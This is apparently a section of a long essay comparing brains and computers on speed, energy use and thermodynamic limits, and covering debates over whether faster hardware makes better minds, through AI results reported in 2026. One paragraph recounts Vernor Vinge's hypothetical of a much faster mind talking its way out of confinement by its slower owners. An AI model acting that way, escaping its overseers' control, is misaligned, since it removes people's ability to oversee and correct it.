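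The 1979 manuscript illustrates the gap with reading speeds. Freitas calculated that a being ten points above us would read 8,000 books a second, and that one ten points below us would need 400 million years to read one book. In these comparisons he confused bits per second with bits per second per kilogram. A ten-point difference means a ten-billion-fold difference in reading speed only if the two brains have the same mass.

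A small gap in Sentience Quotient does not guarantee easy conversation. Bees are within a point or two of us, and nobody has had a conversation with one. A large difference in speed need not prevent conversation, because the faster side can wait. A computer goes through hundreds of millions of clock ticks between two keystrokes and still receives the whole message.

People now hold long conversations with language models running on chips whose SQ is about six points above Freitas's value for a human being. This gap is smaller than his ten-point threshold, so the conversations do not test it directly. But they work because the models learned from human writing, which suggests that a shared language matters more than similar hardware. A much faster mind might still find talking to people tedious, but whether it would talk to them anyway depends on what it wants, which SQ does not measure.

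## Energy use in brains and machines

The Sentience Quotient does not account for power use, where the case for machines is weakest. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. One processor used to run language models draws about 1,000 watts, and a leading supercomputer draws almost 30 million. In 1976 Moravec compared the energy use of brains and computers by how close each came to a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961.

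### The heat released by erasing a bit

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2 of entropy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At an absolute temperature *T*, this means releasing heat of at least

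*E* = *kT* ln 2

for every bit erased. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, that is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts would be enough to erase almost 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Splitting one molecule of ATP, a cell's usual fuel, releases some 15 to 30 times the minimum for one bit.

A computation that erases no information has no minimum energy use. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle keep enough information to run every step backwards. Engineers call this reversible computing, and neither brains nor ordinary chips work this way.

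### Moravec's comparison, then and now

Moravec left out the ln 2 and took the minimum as *kT* at 300 kelvins, or 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. He multiplied this by a system's bits per second to get the least power it could run on, then divided that by the power it actually used. For a brain running at 4 × 10¹³ bits per second on 40 watts, the result is 4 × 10⁻⁹, which he rounded to 10⁻⁸.

The table shows his figures before rounding, along with the same calculation for current hardware. The rows for current hardware include the factor of ln 2 and use the same bits per second as the Sentience Quotients above. Nvidia rates the server at up to 14.3 kilowatts.

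| System | Bits per second | Power | Fraction of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, Moravec's figures | 4 × 10¹³ | 40 W | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| PDP-10 computer | 8.5 × 10⁶ | 10 kW | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Ordinary logic gate of 1976 | 10⁸ | 1 mW | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Superconducting gate at 4 kelvins | 10¹¹ | 0.1 μW | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 20 W | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Nvidia B200 processor | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1 kW | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
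| DGX B200 server | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 14.3 kW | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

One new type of semiconductor logic already matched neurons in energy efficiency, and the superconducting gate was thousands of times better. Moravec therefore thought that a million of the semiconductor gates or ten thousand of the superconducting ones, with a trillion bits of slower storage, might do a brain's work on no more power than a brain uses.

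But he was comparing bare gates with a whole brain, including its wiring and upkeep. This matters a lot, because the PDP-10, a whole computer, was about a hundred million times less efficient than a single gate.

Moravec estimated that keeping superconducting gates at 4 kelvins would take 100 times as much energy as the gates themselves use. Each switch would then use 10⁻¹⁶ joules, still 10,000 times less than the 10⁻¹² joules per bit he calculated for the brain. Real refrigerators need several hundred watts or more for each watt of heat they remove at that temperature, which would reduce this advantage but not eliminate it. Refrigeration is a smaller obstacle than the fact that nobody has built a big general-purpose computer from such gates.

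With modern figures, the brain is about 24 times as efficient as the B200 and 40 times as efficient as the server. This lead is uncertain, because Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing would put the brain's efficiency anywhere from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the limit. The machines' progress is much clearer. Between the PDP-10 of the late 1960s and the B200 of 2024, bits processed per joule rose by a factor of about 40 billion. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the usual rule as a doubling every 1.57 years, which would give a factor of about 70 billion (about 36 doublings) over the same period.

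Single gates are closer to the limit than whole processors. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a modern gate releases between a thousand and a million times the minimum energy each time it switches. A processor does worse because multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes many switches, while the table counts each multiplication as only 16 bits.

### Where the brain's energy goes

Most of the brain's signalling energy goes into pumping sodium ions out of cells. These ions rush in during every spike and at every active synapse, and some leak in all the time. The pump uses one molecule of ATP for every three sodium ions it removes, so one can estimate how much energy each process requires by counting the sodium ions it lets in.

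Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated how much energy each part of signaling uses in rodents and found that spikes used the most. They assumed that a spike lets in four times the minimum sodium it needs, a figure from the squid's giant axon. Later recordings showed that the main neurons of the mammalian cortex let in only 24 per cent more than the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, recalculated the budget and found that synapses use far more energy than spikes.

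| Process | 2001 estimate | 2012 estimate | 2012, including upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 16% |
| Synapses | 40% | 59% | 44% |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 13% | 20% | 15% |
| Upkeep of the cell | Not counted | Not counted | 25% |

Upkeep includes replacing proteins and moving materials along axons. Its energy use is the least certain, with estimates of up to half of the whole brain's energy.

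These budgets do not separate computation from communication. Levy and Calvert (2020) tried to separate them in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, and estimated that the cortex spends about 0.2 watts on computation and over 20 times as much on long-distance communication. The version they published in 2021 gives 0.1 and 3.5 watts. Much of the remaining power turns into heat while cells make ATP, or goes to upkeep and to other parts of the brain.

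How efficient a neuron appears depends heavily on how its energy use is split between communication and computation. By the simplest count, a neuron uses over 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998 per cent of this energy to communication and predicted that one aspect of the remaining computation comes close to the physical limit. Excluding communication would only reduce the ratio from 10⁸ to about 2,000, so the prediction depends heavily on their definition of computation.

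Jamadar (2025) reviewed measurements of the brain's energy use and estimated that the brain uses only about 5 per cent more power, or roughly one watt, when working on a task than when resting.

### Where a chip's energy goes

Chips also spend most of their energy on communication. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* quotes estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. Synapses don't use this extra energy because they have nothing to fetch.

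Answering many users at once, which keeps processors from standing idle, also spreads the energy cost of fetching. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, describes the energy per token, for *b* requests handled at once, as

*E* = *m* + *k*/*b*

where *k* is the energy needed to load the model's parameters and *m* is the energy each request needs for itself. Take a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each. At 1.3 nanojoules for every eight bytes, loading them all takes about 11 joules. A single user has to bear that whole cost for each token, but if a hundred users share it, each pays 0.11 joules. The memory on AI processors is several times cheaper to read than this, but sharing still saves a great deal.

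The energy used by arithmetic itself is getting harder to reduce. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts the minimum for conventional chips at about 100 femtojoules per operation, but the minimum depends on the operation. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, lists Nvidia's Rubin at about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, or 40 femtojoules each. These are 4-bit operations, and the figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

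### Is the brain close to the best possible efficiency?

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky said that the brain's energy efficiency is about a million times below the thermodynamic limit. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argued that practical computers could improve on the brain by far less, perhaps a factor of ten for a machine of the brain's size. If he is right, engineers who match the brain's efficiency will have little room to improve on it.

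Cannell's case rests partly on reliability, because heat constantly disturbs whatever represents a bit. A bit with energy *E* is in the wrong state with a probability of roughly *e*^(−*E*/*kT*). At room temperature *kT* is 0.026 electronvolts, so a bit of 0.1 electronvolts is wrong about 2 per cent of the time, while a bit of 1 electronvolt is wrong less than once in 10¹⁶ times. A reliable bit therefore needs about 1 electronvolt, which is about fifty times Landauer's minimum.

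He then applied this to wiring by treating a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses one bit's energy to pass the bit to the next. This gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to what real chips use. He estimated that the brain has about a billion metres of wiring carrying ten bits per second, so its signals need at least one watt. He added 0.1 to 1 watt for synapses, which he thought need about 100,000 ions to multiply a signal by a graded strength with 8-bit accuracy.

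Cannell also used energy to explain why the brain is slow. If each operation uses the same amount of energy, power rises in proportion to speed. A machine with the brain's efficiency and a million times its speed would draw 10 to 20 megawatts, about the same as Drexler's sapphire block.

The fullest reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, accepts that a reliable bit needs a lot of energy but argues that a machine could recover most of it when erasing the bit, and would have to release only *kT* ln 2 as heat. It also argues that moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard disk drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and that physics does not require graded signals. DaemonicSigil calculates that multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally needs a minimum of less than 0.32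 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 that Cannell allowed.

Other critics disputed the model of the wire. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), which announced the winners of a small prize for checking Cannell's claims, cites the physicist Steven Byrnes. Byrnes argued that the voltage in a short wire on a chip rises along the whole length at almost the same time, so the segments do not copy a bit from one to the next.

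Another winner, who used the name spxtr, gave a counterexample based on a real cable 100 metres long. If one watt enters at a frequency of 5 gigahertz, 0.094 watts come out and the rest becomes heat. Claude Shannon's formula gives the most information a channel can carry, where *B* is the range of frequencies, *S* the signal power and *N* the noise power:

*C* = *B* log₂ (1 + *S*/*N*) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits per second

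The loss is then about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, almost 200 times less than the 10 femtojoules that Cannell had given as the lowest possible. The cable shows that his figure is not a law of physics, but because it is nearly three centimetres thick, it does not show that the tiny wires on a chip could do as well. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

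Cannell answered DaemonicSigil that he had meant conventional computers, which lose all the energy of a bit when they erase it. He said brains do the same. His question was how good a machine can be with that loss, while his critics were asking about machines that avoid it. He thought reversible computers might never be practical and that almost nobody was working on them. The start-up Vaire Computing has since tested a chip that recovers some of its energy.

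The critics are right about thermodynamics. The physicist Jess Riedel had also told Carlsmith's project that the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). Cannell may still be roughly right about the machines that engineers can build in the next decade or two, which depends on manufacturing and cost.

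### Operations per joule

Whether machines already match the brain's energy efficiency depends on how many operations the brain is assumed to perform. Olin-Ammentorp counts one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, a firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second and 20 watts of power, this gives 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Sharma starts from published totals of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) assumes 10¹⁸ operations per second and 25 watts.

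| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, Olin-Ammentorp | 3.5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, Sharma | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Brain, *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| El Capitan supercomputer, 64-bit | 5.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Nvidia B200, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| Nvidia B200, 4-bit | 9 × 10¹² |

Estimates of the brain's energy efficiency differ by a factor of more than 10,000. By the lowest estimate, the best chips have matched the brain, although most of the 170 AI processors in a survey that Olin-Ammentorp used had not. Sharma concludes that the brain is still about 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as AI hardware in ordinary use, where processors rarely reach their advertised speeds.

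The supercomputer El Capitan, which led the world rankings in 2025, draws 29.58 megawatts, as much as 1.5 million brains, but at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain it does the arithmetic of only about 1,700. According to the International Energy Agency, all the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts, compared with about 160 gigawatts for the brains of eight billion people. The agency expects data centres to average about 108 gigawatts by 2030. The largest single AI sites are being built to draw a gigawatt or more, and one gigawatt is the power used by 50 million brains.

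### Energy for the same task

Comparing energy per task avoids the problem of counting operations in a brain. People speak about 200 words per minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this figure with measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia processors and found that the models generally used less energy per word when they handled many requests at once.

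The result of an energy comparison depends on what it includes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that such comparisons are meaningful only if their boundaries are explicit. In August 2025 Google reported that a median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, including cooling and idle machines, and 0.10 watt-hours for the AI chips alone. Google did not say how long its median answer was. *Photons = Tokens* takes 1.8 joules as a typical figure for one token. The table compares these figures with the energy a person uses to produce 300 words.

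| Task | What one counts | Joules |
|---|---|---|
| Person speaking for 1.5 minutes | Extra energy for thinking, 1 W | 90 |
| Person speaking for 1.5 minutes | Brain, 20 W | 1,800 |
| Person writing for 15 minutes | Brain, 20 W | 18,000 |
| Person writing for 15 minutes | Whole body, 100 W | 90,000 |
| Median Gemini request, 2025 | AI chips only | 360 |
| Median Gemini request, 2025 | Everything in the data centre | 864 |
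| Model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering | 1.8 joules per token | About 19,000 |

A language model now uses less energy to write a short answer than a person's brain does. A model that reasons at length uses about as much as the brain, and an AI agent that works for hours can use far more. These comparisons count all of the brain's power use, because the brain cannot think without the 20 watts it uses besides the extra watt for thinking. If only that extra watt were counted, people would appear the most efficient.

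Machines use much more energy to learn than people do. A person uses about 22 megawatt-hours in the first 25 years of life, counting the whole body at 100 watts. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that this would train a model with about 10 billion parameters, while the largest training runs take billions of watt-hours, as much as at least 45 people use in those 25 years. But a model can be copied without repeating the training, whereas every person has to grow up separately.

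### Chips modelled on neurons

Neuromorphic chips imitate features of the brain that save energy. Most keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and many send spikes, so a circuit does almost nothing until a signal arrives. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million simple neurons and ran on about 70 milliwatts. It used 26,000 femtojoules each time a spike reached a synapse. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by Olin-Ammentorp's count of such events gives 30 to 300 femtojoules per event, so the brain was about 90 to 900 times as efficient as TrueNorth.

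Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts. Enough of these machines to provide 100 trillion synapses would draw about 2 megawatts, or 100,000 times as much as a brain. The accelerated chips built at Heidelberg give up some of the possible energy saving to run faster.

Copying only the brain's arrangement of memory may be more useful. IBM's NorthPole chip doesn't use spikes, but it stores a network's parameters beside its arithmetic circuits. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 of these chips and reported 73 times the energy efficiency of the graphics processor that responded fastest. But each chip holds only 224 megabytes, so a large model would need thousands of them.

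### Computers made from living neurons

Some researchers use neurons as the hardware. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. The electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. After a hit the cells received a predictable signal, and after a miss they received random noise. Within five minutes the rallies grew longer, though the cells still played badly.

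The company began selling a computer of this kind, the CL1, in 2025 for about $35,000. It keeps its neurons alive for up to six months. A rack of 30 draws around 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts per computer. At the brain's average of 0.23 nanowatts per neuron, its 800,000 neurons need only 0.2 milliwatts, so nearly all the power goes to electronics and life support. A human body supports the brain's 86 billion neurons on about 80 watts.

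Machines that compute with living neurons would support Moravec's view that robots might use living tissue wherever it was the best material, but nobody has shown that they do useful computing with less energy than a chip. Their signals are also as slow as those of other neurons.

### What efficiency means for competition

The brain's clearest remaining advantage over machines is that it uses less energy to run one large mind by itself. It keeps about 59 terabytes ready for use on 20 watts, while a Rubin processor keeps 0.288 terabytes ready on about 2,000 watts, which is 20,000 times less per watt. A machine can make up for this by sharing its memory among many users, which a brain does not need to do.

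This counts against any claim that biology loses to machines on every measure. It does not show that brains will win overall, because the most energy-efficient design is not always the most useful. In the discussion below *Brain Efficiency*, one reader noted that birds fly efficiently, but aircraft burn cheap fuel and fly much faster. Cannell accepted that a machine drawing a kilowatt for each human-level mind would be affordable, since workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they run on. Even a machine that drew 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as a brain, would use only $2 worth of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

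Genetic engineers also could not easily extend biology's lead by improving spikes, which already use only 24 per cent more sodium than the minimum they need. They might save more energy at synapses, which use most of the signalling energy, but might lose reliability or speed.

Energy matters more when a machine must carry its own supply. A humanoid robot's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours. That would run a brain for 100 hours but a B200 for only two hours, even if the robot stood still. Robots therefore carry smaller processors or depend on a connection to a data centre.

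## Whether faster parts and larger memories make a better mind

Speed, memory and low power are properties of parts. To reach a conclusion about minds, Freitas, Moravec and Kurzweil also needed their fourth premise, that an advantage in the parts carries over to the mind that runs on them. Moravec's doctoral adviser raised an early objection to this premise.

### McCarthy's comments on Moravec's essay

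John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", directed the Stanford laboratory where Moravec was a student. He replied to Moravec's 1976 essay in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas then available would produce human-level intelligence or vision even on computers a billion times more powerful, which was a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough.

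Both opinions make sense if artificial intelligence lacked ideas more than computing power. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy joked that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own figures for vision. Moravec had assumed a thousand simple operations per picture, each of which took a PDP-10 computer 160 seconds. The PDP-10 should therefore have been able to process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and McCarthy expected a newer model to need only nine hours. If speed were all that was missing, someone could have left a computer running overnight and had a humanlike analysis of one photograph by morning, but nobody had a program that could do this.

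A slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can, so slowness by itself only delays the result. But people also need speed to find the right program. At 44 hours per picture, testing a vision program on a thousand pictures would take five years. Moravec argued in the essay that more power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment, and that the results would often suggest improvements. McCarthy accepted part of this, writing that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" the millionfold increase.

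### A dog's mind at high speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that speed alone has limits. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would gain any human insight. He called a mind equal to a human one but faster "weak superhumanity", and used "strong superhumanity" for a difference in kind, like that between people and dogs.

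Running a mind faster lets it solve sooner the problems it would eventually have solved, but doesn't help with problems it could never solve, as algebra seems to be for a dog. People can learn from one another and write down their results, so a thousand extra years of human thought would achieve a great deal. Even weak superhumanity, meaning a humanlike mind that is only faster, would therefore be formidable. Vinge pictured a mind locked in a house by owners who think a million times more slowly. He expected it to talk its way out within a few years of its own time, each of which would last about half a minute for the owners.

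Extra speed helps little with some problems, though. A program that tries every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices needs 2ⁿ trials. A million is about 2²⁰, so a machine a million times faster can handle only 20 more choices in the same time, whereas a better method can handle far more.

Extra brain tissue does not guarantee a better mind. In 2014 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times as many as in a human brain. Almost all were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cerebral cortex had 5.6 billion, about a third as many as the human cortex.

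### Whether software would keep up

Kurzweil acknowledged in his talk for Edge that people disagreed more about whether the software would arrive than about the hardware. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in 2011 that human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch (AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*). He thought scientists were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045.

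The biomedical engineer Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, compared brain science with astronomy. While transport improved from propeller planes to rockets, astronomers discovered that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought, so the distance to cover grew faster than the vehicles improved. He expected neuroscientists to keep finding more complexity in the brain.

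In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained that software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". He added that the problems processors must solve grow as impressively as the processors do.

Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument* that plenty of complex software is reliable, such as the programs that land aircraft, and that Lanier had ignored his plan to get the software of intelligence by reverse engineering the brain. In 2005 he added that programs improve even on fixed hardware. Between 1945 and 1985, mathematicians cut the number of operations needed to solve one standard type of equation by a factor of 300,000. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be hopelessly complex, because the human genome, once compressed, holds only some 30 to 100 million bytes.

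The genome argument is weaker than it looks, because a design with a short description can still be hard to work out from the finished brain. But Kurzweil was right that a fairly simple design can produce a complex mind if most of its abilities are learned. The program that defines a language model can be a few hundred lines long, and almost everything the model can do comes from training.

Engineers eventually took Allen's third route, building very large networks of simplified neurons and training them on text without first understanding the brain. So brain science neither held artificial intelligence back, as Allen and Loeb expected, nor supplied most of its software, as Kurzweil expected. Loeb did predict, however, that dense networks of "1950s style neurons" would be hugely disruptive without any further discoveries.

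### The slowest stage sets the pace

Even good software on fast hardware may have to wait for something slow. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. If a part takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

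Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for an experiment.

| Speed of thinking | Thinking | Waiting | Whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 days | 20 days | 100 days | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 8 days | 20 days | 28 days | 3.6 |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.9 hours | 20 days | 20.1 days | 5.0 |
| A million times faster | 7 seconds | 20 days | 20 days | 5.0 |

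The first tenfold increase saves 72 days. Going from a thousand times faster to a million times saves less than two hours.

Moravec ran into this kind of limit himself in 1992, when he tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The program had to keep realigning two grids of data, and the processors spent most of their time waiting for messages. In an exchange with Robin Hanson, published in Hanson (1998), *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, he said he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

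People can be the slow stage too. If a person takes ten seconds to answer a question, the wait would feel like 116 days to a mind a million times faster. Companies that use artificial intelligence to write software face a milder version of this problem. In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic said the code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If writing code had been half of an engineer's job, and the other half still took as long as before, the whole job would go only about twice as fast.

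Amdahl's formula assumes that the waiting time is fixed, but a fast thinker may shorten it. It could choose experiments more carefully, run many at once or replace some with simulations. *The Coming Technological Singularity* makes a similar point about people, who can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. If better planning cut the 20 days of waiting to two, the project in the table would go 50 times faster. Still, speed should help most in work with hardly any waiting, such as mathematics, and least in work such as drug trials, where patients need time to get better or worse.

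### Ten bits per second

The human brain seems to have a slow stage of its own. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, which is ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

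2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

They also explained it to The Transmitter by saying that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10.

Only differences that matter to the task count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where the text depends on which key someone presses, not how hard they press it.

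People take in information slowly even when they don't have to use their fingers, so slow fingers do not explain the low rate. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspect it first, and one record holder took about 5.5 seconds to take in one of roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, which is 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Another, who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, took in about 5 bits per second.

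Zheng and Meister calculated that one cone, a daylight receptor in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. Each eye has about 6 million cones, which together can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, over a hundred million times what the typist uses.

Most objections concern what the figure leaves out. In a January 2025 news item, Case Western Reserve University reported that its neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found the result "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that unconscious ones, such as walking, could have much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, roughly calculates that if 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, recorded ten times a second, describing posture alone takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second. But this treats every position as equally likely and unrelated to the one before. An arm's movement is highly predictable,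 so the true figure must be lower, though it could well be above 10 bits per second.

Others doubt that the rate is constant. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) describes an experiment in which people followed a moving target. Lam and Zénon separated people's predictions from their corrections of errors. The information in the corrections, which they took as a measure of the brain's processing rate, rose as the task got harder. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower figure of 3 to 4 bits per second for the capacity to select and prioritise information. The rates in Zheng and Meister's own table range from about 5 bits per second for memorising digits to 50 for recognising objects. Ten bits per second is best read as a rough estimate of the rate of deliberate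 behaviour.

Nobody knows why the rate is so low. Zheng and Meister think much of the explanation is that people pursue one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although considering them all at once would help greatly. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel.

A mind with a low output rate may still do a lot of thinking. Choosing one chess move from about 30 takes five bits, however good the move is. The chess computer Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes to make that choice. A higher output rate therefore does not necessarily make a mind better. Zheng and Meister overlook this when they predict that machines will excel at every human task "simply because their computing power doubles every two years".

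### How fast people and language models produce text

A language model's writing speed is easy to compare with a person's. Large commercial models commonly write 50 to 200 tokens per second, and an English token averages about three-quarters of a word. Smaller models can be much faster. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that OpenAI said could write more than 1,000 tokens per second on chips made by Cerebras. The table uses the typist's five bits per word throughout.

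| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Speaking to an audience | 160 | 13 |
| Silent reading | About 240 | 20 |
| Language model at 100 tokens per second | 4,500 | 375 |
| Language model at 1,000 tokens per second | 45,000 | 3,750 |

Zheng and Meister's figure for reading is higher, at 28 to 45 bits per second.

A model therefore writes roughly 30 to 300 times as fast as a person speaks, but a processor's clock ticks about four million times as fast as a neuron can fire. Most of this advantage disappears because a model performs billions of operations for every token and has to fetch its parameters from memory. Reasoning reduces the advantage further. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens per second takes 100 seconds to start answering, and people often answer faster than that.

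The larger practical advantage is that a company can run thousands of copies of a model on the same problem. The copies can follow many lines of thought at once, which Meister said people cannot do.

### What machines could do by late 2026

By late 2026, AI had produced important mathematical results. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that five outside experts accepted the proof the next month. In December, GeekRadar reported that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces.

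The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, takes exponential time to solve. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic reported that one of its models had found the core of another refutation with no human input. The machines found a new idea themselves, whereas McCarthy had thought that the field was waiting for new ideas from people. For very large puzzles, this idea saves more time than any fixed increase in speed.

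Models also often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics and programming, a machine can quickly check its own work with a proof checker or a set of tests. It can try thousands of approaches and keep the ones that pass. Because it spends little time waiting for each check, a faster machine gets results sooner.

The same models still make mistakes that few people would make. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and small changes to a question. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in everyday use. Visual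 perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped there far less than it did with text. This illustrates Vinge's point on a small scale, because a model that has misread a picture gains little from thinking about it for longer.

Controlling a body is harder still. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Developers did not design these models mainly for robots, and models built for robots can do better at tasks they have practised.

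### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get a computer to perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec used evolution to explain why people are better at perception than at arithmetic. In 2008, in *Scientific American*'s "Rise of the Robots", he wrote that our ancestors had to find food, escape predators and protect their young, so hundreds of millions of years of selection had refined perception and navigation. Arithmetic was irrelevant to survival. In 2000 he had estimated that a person doing a sum uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit per second, and that if a surgeon could rewire the brain into ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations per second, it would be a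 million times faster than an early computer. On this account, arithmetic is a poor test of how much computing a brain does, and vision is a much better one.

The results of 2026 fit Moravec's paradox only partly. As he would have predicted, models do better at proofs than at controlling a body, where they are still far behind people. But computers now recognise faces and transcribe speech about as well as people do, and the best models answered nearly every question even on a test designed to make them fail. Moravec's forecast of humanlike robots by 2040 is still open, but the lizard-like machines he expected by 2010, able to dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish, did not arrive on time.

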